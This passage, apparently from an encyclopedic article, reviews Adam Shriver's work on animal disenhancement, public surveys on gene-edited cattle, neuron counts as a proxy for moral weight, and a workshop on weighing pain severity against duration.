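Philosophers often call such changes "disenhancements", which suggests that the animal has lost something. Shriver challenged the word in "The Welfarist Account of Disenhancement as Applied to Nonhuman Animals", a chapter in Bovenkerk and Keulartz's *Animals in Our Midst* (2021). On his definition, a change is a disenhancement only if it lowers an animal's chance of a good life in its particular circumstances. Removing a cow's horns would be a disenhancement if the horns protected her from a harmful parasite, but not if there were no such parasite and the horns did nothing for her welfare. A pig that can't feel the unpleasantness of pain is enhanced if it avoids suffering and comes to no further harm, but disenhanced if its injuries lead to worse suffering later.

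Awkwardly, Shriver's definition can count the loss of almost any capacity as an enhancement if the environment is bad enough. He leaves room for this objection by saying that an enhancement can still be wrong, for instance if it makes us complicit in an unjust practice. So even if painless pigs count as enhanced, someone still has to show that producing them is better than giving ordinary pigs more space.

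### What people say about gene-edited cattle

Surveys cast doubt on the fifth premise, that people would eat the meat. *What do people think about genetic engineering?* (2023), a review of surveys, found that most people in almost every country studied between 1987 and 2006 rejected food from genetically modified animals. Shriver and McConnachie suspected that general questions made people imagine something like headless chickens, and that people would feel differently about a modest change made for the animal's benefit. Shriver helped test this in two surveys of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

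In *Public attitudes towards genetically modified polled cattle* ("polled" means hornless), McConnachie, Hötzel and colleagues (2019) analysed answers from 434 of the 598 people they recruited. Participants first read that farms remove the horns of almost all American dairy cattle for safety, by burning or cutting out the tissue, and that this is painful and done without painkillers about 80% of the time. They then read that genetic modification could give all calves a gene for hornlessness already found in some breeds. Of the 434, 65.7% rated the modification as good and 23.1% as bad, while 66.0% said they would consume products from the cattle and 22.6% said they would not.

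The sample was more liberal, more educated and less religious than the country as a whole, and 61% had heard or read nothing about dehorning before. The description presented genetic modification as the only alternative, although farmers could also use painkillers or breed hornless cattle conventionally. About one in nine participants mentioned another alternative without being prompted.

Ritter, Shriver and colleagues (2019), in *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, tested how much the stated purpose of a genetic modification affects people's attitudes to it. They randomly assigned 957 people to one of ten short descriptions of cattle modified to be hornless or resistant to disease. Each description said the change was meant to improve animal welfare, cut costs, protect workers or do all three, or gave no purpose. Participants rated how good, appropriate and acceptable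 the change was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive). They weighted the results to bring the sample closer to the US population in age, sex and education.

| Comparison | Result on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| All participants | average of 4.0 |
| Disease-resistant cattle | average of 4.5 |
| Hornless cattle | average of 3.7 |
| Disease resistance: welfare instead of cost | 1.00 higher |
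| Hornlessness: welfare instead of cost | 0.86 higher |
| Hornlessness: welfare instead of no stated purpose | 0.95 higher |

Ritter and colleagues reported average scores, not the share of people in favour, so they give no percentage to compare with McConnachie's 66%. McConnachie's average rating was 4.9, well above Ritter's 3.7 for hornless cattle. One likely reason is that Ritter's descriptions mentioned dehorning surgery at most and never said that it hurts. However, the wording may not explain the whole gap, because Ritter's score combines three questions and is weighted, while McConnachie's is an unweighted average from one question. The random assignment is better evidence, and it shows that people like the same change more when its purpose is to help the animal.

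These results are better evidence of how people react to a description than of what they will buy. Nobody in either survey saw a price or a label, or had to choose between two cartons of milk. Figdor had predicted that people who buy cheap meat would keep buying whatever is cheapest, so engineered animals would have to cost no more than ordinary ones.

Neither survey asked about animals that feel no pain, and support for hornless cows may not extend to them. The closest evidence concerns laboratory animals. An Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post describes a survey in which vegetarians and members of the animal protection community strongly opposed making pain-free animals for experiments. In the comments on his own blog post, Shriver cited a Johns Hopkins study in which most people thought it wrong to create such animals for research, but also thought that if the animals already existed, researchers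 would be obliged to use them in place of normal ones. He hoped this meant that people's initial revulsion might fade. But the two answers are consistent, since someone can object to creating these animals and still prefer that researchers use them once they exist.

### Industry and regulation

Shriver later returned to the idea in an online discussion among effective altruists, after California voters passed Proposition 12, a 2018 law on the confinement of farm animals. He argued that most animal welfare campaigns threaten the profits of meat producers such as Tyson, JBS and Smithfield, which he considers as politically powerful as the oil and tobacco industries. A $100 million campaign, he said, might provoke $200 million of advertising in reply. He said that gene editing to reduce suffering is still fairly neglected and does not threaten these companies' business, so they might even help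 to overcome the public's dislike of it.

A company may have no reason to fight a change and still have no reason to pay for it. Disease resistance saves farmers money, and hornless calves spare them a procedure. Painlessness has no such obvious financial benefit, and Shriver himself wrote that it might lead to more bruising and require extra precautions. The argument is therefore strongest for the modest changes in the 2018 paper.

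Those changes are also much closer to practical use. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2023), researchers had already created hornless cows, heat-tolerant cows, pigs resistant to a devastating virus and chickens resistant to avian flu, while animals that feel no pain were only a proposal. According to yourgenome's *Genomic conversations*, two genetically edited animals had been approved for Americans to eat as of 2023, both under tightly controlled conditions.

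When someone in the discussion asked whether gene editing to reduce suffering was available, Shriver pointed to a good amount of laboratory research on knocking out pain and other unpleasant states. He said that how close it is to use depends on what regulators would require and which tests would show that the animals are better off. The second condition raises the same problem as the P311 mice, because researchers would have to determine whether an animal has stopped suffering or only stopped showing it.

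## Evidence reviews and an expert workshop for Rethink Priorities

The fire crew in Shriver's example could estimate how likely a fish is to be sentient, but not how much a sentient fish can suffer compared with a cow. Rethink Priorities worked on this problem in its Moral Weight Project, which estimated animals' welfare ranges relative to a human's to help people divide resources between species. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in.

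Shriver was the sole author of the project's report on neuron counts. He, Bob Fischer and Michael St. Jules wrote a companion report on conscious subsystems. He and William McAuliffe wrote two reports on whether a short, severe pain is worse than a long, milder one.

### Neuron counts as a proxy

One shortcut is to weigh animals by their number of neurons (nerve cells). Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discussed the idea in 2013. In 2020, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears suggested it as a way for economists to include animals in cost-benefit analysis, much as they use consumption as a rough measure of human well-being. The philosopher William MacAskill called it "a very rough heuristic" in a draft of his book *What We Owe the Future*. The blogger Scott Alexander used it in 2021 to compare beef with chicken. By his figures, someone who eats equal calories of each kills about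 42 chickens and 0.3 cows a year, and someone who switches entirely to beef kills 0.6 cows. If a cow counts as ten chickens, the switch cuts the total from 45 chicken-equivalents to 6, but using a larger multiplier or giving some weight to the climate could change whether the switch is better.

Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* (2022), gives an example of the method. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, a ratio of about 390. If moral weight rises in proportion to neurons, one unit of chicken welfare is worth 1/390, or 0.002564, of a human unit. Suppose we can either raise the welfare of ten humans by 2 units each or do the same for 5,000 chickens:

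- Humans: 10 × 2 = 20
- Chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64

The report mistakenly gives 12.82 for the chickens and concludes that helping the humans is better. That figure is what 5,000 chickens would gain at one unit each. The correct sum favours the chickens, as it would for any number of them above 3,900. Shriver's case against neuron counts does not depend on this example.

His first worry is that a neuron count may not measure what its users care about, which is presumably how much information a brain can process. That also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far apart they are and how fast they fire. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, and large bodies need extra neurons just for sensation and movement. If pleasure and pain are what matter, only some of the brain's processing is relevant, and nobody can measure that for a whole brain, so the measure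 can't be both easy to use and accurate.

Neuron counts are hard to obtain for farmed fish. One forum contributor found published counts only for tiny species such as zebrafish, and estimates for a 3 kg salmon ranged from 8 million to about 130 million neurons.

### Four arguments for the proxy

Shriver found few explicit arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight, so he set out the strongest ones he could construct. The most familiar has two steps: animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals count for more. The first step is roughly true but has striking exceptions, such as bees, which can recognise by touch an object they have only seen. The second step is worse. Hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence can even make suffering milder, since a person can remember that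 the pain will soon be over. (It can presumably also make suffering worse, through dread, so this last point doesn't settle much.)

Another argument is that a larger brain may contain more minds. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules consider the idea that parts of a brain have experiences the person cannot report. If the number of such parts rises with neurons, a human could contain about 400 times as many as a chicken. Someone who gives each of the argument's two premises only a 20% chance should then expect a human brain to hold about 17 times as many subjects (0.2 × 0.2 × 400, plus 0.96 for the case where there is just one). The authors give the premises much lower odds. On standard functionalist theories, a state is conscious because of how it relates to sensation, behaviour and other mental states, and a clump of neurons inside a human brain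 is unlikely to have the right relations. Theories permissive enough to allow conscious clumps would also make mites and ants more likely to be conscious, which could shift priorities towards them and away from humans. The authors advise against acting on the idea for now.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs broadly agreed with that advice but questioned the assumption that subsystems don't overlap. If they do, there may be no definite number to count. Roelofs also pointed to the brain's two hemispheres as a promising case, because people who have had one removed are still conscious.

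The argument closest to Shriver's earlier work is that extra neurons make pleasure and pain more intense. Since people can report how they feel, studies of human brains should be able to detect this, but they have found no consistent pattern. In one study, people with a thicker midcingulate cortex were more sensitive to painful heat, but in chronic pain researchers most often find less tissue in pain-related regions. Pain doesn't simply increase brain activity either. In 2013 Tor Wager's group used machine learning to recognise acute pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy, and the pattern included regions where activity fell. Rainville's hypnosis experiment did link unpleasantness to activity in the anterior cingulate, but such results compare states within one person and don't show that someone with more active neurons is in more pain than someone else.

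These studies can't rule out a difference between species, because neuron counts vary much less among people than between humans and chickens. Shriver's more general thought experiment replaces one direct connection in a simple network with a relay of five extra neurons, each of which always triggers the next. The network then has 62.5% more neurons but does exactly what it did before. It is hard to believe that it could suffer 62.5% more, and no test could show that it did. Shriver concedes that evolution and development remove most useless neurons, so in real animals the extra ones usually do something. But they may let an animal respond to pain more flexibly without making the pain any worse.

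More neurons might also make experience richer. Shriver responds partly by separating the sensory and affective dimensions of experience. Suppose two people enjoy blueberries equally, but one can taste finer differences between berries. If only pleasure and suffering matter, as the report assumes, the finer palate adds nothing. A finer sense of how good or bad something feels is more relevant. Drawing on an unpublished draft by the philosopher Henry Shevlin, Shriver says the extra gradations could either fit between the same two extremes or push the extremes further apart. Only the second would widen the welfare range, and he sees no particular reason to favour it.

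Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who study the intensity of animal pain, developed a similar distinction in 2025. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing the report, Alonso explained that they separate the range of an animal's feelings from their resolution, or how finely the animal can tell one intensity from another. Either can evolve without the other. If extra neurons mostly improve resolution, we can't tell from neuron counts how bad an animal's worst pain is.

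The remaining argument is that some abilities need a minimum number of neurons. Pain, for instance, seems to require some representation of the body, a way to register intensity and a connection to behaviour. Shriver accepts this, but if the abilities are what matter, we can test for them directly. Candidates include reversal learning (unlearning a rule when it flips) and trace conditioning (linking two events separated by a gap), which some animals with small brains can do.

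Shriver concludes that neuron counts could be one part of a combined score but should not be the sole measure. Using them would still be better than ignoring animals, as economists usually do. He also wants any score to give some weight to the view that a shrimp's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. The forum summary describes the three arguments it covers as failures, which is a little harsher than the full report. In the full report, the argument from minimum capacity, for example, remains a reason to include neuron counts in a combined score.

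### The critics' case for more weight

Several people on the forum thought Shriver was too critical of neuron counts. One suggested that animals with more neurons probably also have more connections and faster signals, so the count could predict processing power well even if it contributes little to that power. This is plausible on average. Bees are an exception, but one example doesn't establish how common exceptions are.

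Another commenter said that people who link neurons to intensity usually assume hidden experiences, which studies based on self-reports can't detect. Shriver replied that the companion report would deal with those, and that Budolfson, Spears and MacAskill did not appear to be assuming them. A third commenter imagined two robots sharing a room, one that runs on 1,000 identical servers and hates the light, and one that runs on a single server and hates the dark. The commenter thought it obvious that the first robot's experience counts a thousand times over, which may be true of complete copies, but a human brain is not made up of 390 copies of a chicken's brain.

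Others proposed counting only the relevant neurons. Shriver agreed that counting only those involved in pain and other emotions would be ideal, but said researchers disagree too much about which those are. He also doubted that only cortical neurons should be counted, because prominent scientists such as Jaak Panksepp deny that the cortex is what matters for valence, and because it is unclear what to count in animals without a cortex.

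A more practical complaint came from someone who wanted a spreadsheet that government economists could use. Neuron counts are available or easy to estimate for many species, but few species have been tested on tasks such as trace conditioning. A reply under Rethink Priorities' summary suggested that the best single proxy might be the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size. One reason given was that it discounts animals less steeply than neuron counts do. That is an advantage only if we already know that the steeper discount is wrong. Also, according to Shriver's own report, capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

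In a later forum debate, a critic listed the small role of neuron counts among four choices that had made the project's results more favorable to animals. Pigs have about 200 times fewer neurons than humans, yet the project's median estimate gave them about half a human's welfare range. Fischer, who led the project, replied that giving neuron counts considerably more weight would change little. An ordinary average supports his reply. The project's median for chickens was about 0.33 of a human's range, and an estimate based on neurons alone would be 0.0026. Weighting the two equally gives about 0.17, and a tenfold cut would require putting about 91% of the weight on neurons. But a geometric average, the square root of the two figures' product, gives about 0.03. Critics could therefore accept Shriver's combined score and still get a much lower number by using a geometric average.

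Fischer's later book on comparing welfare across species has revived the question. One commenter found that its estimates roughly follow neuron counts raised to the power of 0.188, so that 390 times as many neurons would mean only about three times the welfare range. Another researcher warned against reading much into this fit. In surveys, total brain size and the encephalization quotient had predicted how much people value different animals about as well as cortical neuron counts did. With so few species and so many correlated traits, the fit can't show that neuron count is the trait that matters. Birds with small brains densely packed with neurons would make a better test.

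### Remarks on AI

Shriver's known published remarks on AI are brief, and both come from these reports. In the neuron report, Shriver notes that the measure might in principle apply to artificial intelligence if it stands for information-processing capacity, but he says that comparison is beyond the report's scope. In the other remark, Fischer and colleagues, including Shriver, write that digital minds might also have conscious subsystems, possibly more than humans have. If most of the future's value lies in such minds, this could give people who already prioritise the long-term future another reason to do so.

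### Severity against duration

A funder who knew an animal's exact welfare range would still not know whether to spend money on making slaughter less painful, which is brief and can be agonising, or on reducing lameness, which is milder and can last for weeks. The obvious method, which goes back to Bentham, is to multiply severity by duration. In one published calculation, a chicken's slaughter takes 30 seconds and the rest of its life lasts 135,360 times as long, so slaughter would have to be 135,360 times as severe to matter as much.

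In their first report, McAuliffe and Shriver examined whether this method is good enough. One problem is that badness may rise faster than severity. The numbers below are purely illustrative:

| Pain | Severity | Hours | Severity × hours | Severity squared × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and mild | 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Short and severe | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2,500 |

Multiplying severity by duration makes the long pain four times as bad as the short one, but if badness grows with the square of severity, the short pain is about six times as bad as the long one. Multiplication also assumes that a severity of 50 is 25 times a severity of 2, but researchers may only be able to rank pains from milder to worse. It can also understate how bad long pains are, because a pain that lasts for months may prevent an animal from enjoying anything else.

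Asking people doesn't resolve this. In well-known experiments, people preferred a painful procedure that tapered off slowly to one that stopped sooner, even though the slower one involved more pain in total. In a study of health choices, most people seemed to add severity and duration, and only a minority seemed to multiply them. Some philosophers hold that no amount of mild pain can be as bad as extreme suffering. McAuliffe and Shriver worried that giving extreme pain infinite weight would mean neglecting every lesser pain.

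### The 2023 workshop

McAuliffe and Shriver then consulted specialists at a workshop they led at the University of British Columbia on 27 and 28 April 2023. The workshop, funded by Open Philanthropy, addressed how to test whether severity or duration contributes more to the overall badness of an experience. Their write-up for Rethink Priorities, *"Dimensions of Pain" workshop*, lists fourteen participants, including the pain scientist Jeff Mogil, the philosopher Murat Aydede and Shriver's earlier collaborators Daniel Weary and Fiona Moultrie.

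The participants did not trust any single behavioural test. Researchers could teach an animal that one place brings a short, severe pain and another a longer, milder one, then see which place it avoids. This probably exaggerates severity, because severe pain evolved to make an animal abandon everything else, even if that harms it in the long term. Researchers could instead measure how hard an animal will work to avoid each pain. But no animal can work 100,000 times harder in one session, so this test probably understates how much worse the severe pain is. Researchers would then multiply the result by how long each pain lasts on a farm, which assumes that multiplication is the right method.

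Two tests with opposite biases can still be informative if they agree, but McAuliffe and Shriver thought these biases were too large for agreement to be likely.

Experiments also could not reproduce the worst pains on farms. One of the more promising proposals compared an injection that hurts for 60 to 90 minutes with one that leaves an animal oversensitive for about three weeks, a much smaller difference than that between slaughter and a lifetime of lameness. Another proposal was to compare sepsis with chronic hunger in breeding chickens, but an ethics board would be unlikely to approve it. The septic birds would also be too ill to do the test, and the hungry ones have trouble learning. Brain measurements would not solve the problem either. Gregory Corder, one of the participants, had found neurons in mice that seem to track the unpleasantness of pain, but nobody has a measure that adds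 up unpleasantness over a lifetime.

Before the workshop, the authors had hoped for an experiment that used realistic pains in farm animals. Afterwards they preferred to find out whether the worst pains can be thousands of times worse than moderate ones in any species, starting with laboratory animals and especially humans. They argued that if the gap is that wide in people or rats, anyone who thinks it is narrower in chickens should have to show why. They cite a survey in which people rated their worst experience, on average, over 100,000 times as bad as their second worst. The equivalent figure for pleasures was 7.2. They treat this as slight evidence for a very wide gap, which is about right, since a few enormous answers can dominate an average.

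The participants disagreed about what to do in the meantime. One thought that brief, severe harms already get too much attention because they are conspicuous. Others replied that such harms are easier to expose and fix. For example, a farmer can see the pain of surgical castration and treat it, while the effects of castration with a tight band are less visible and last longer. McAuliffe and Shriver gave priority to duration. If one harm lasts thousands of times longer than another and is at least moderately severe, Rethink Priorities advises presuming that it causes more suffering overall. McAuliffe and Shriver's main reason is that moderate pain is already bad enough to make an animal act, so it is unclear why evolution would have produced pains thousands of times worse.

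The survey is evidence against that guess about evolution, though the guess is reasonable and the authors remained uncertain. They put about a 20% chance on the most severe harms causing farmed animals at least as much suffering as the longest-lasting ones. They also suggested spending perhaps 20% of resources on the most severe pains, but this doesn't follow from the 20% chance, because how much to spend also depends on what each harm costs to prevent. The participants who favoured acting on brief, severe harms had argued that those are easier to fix.
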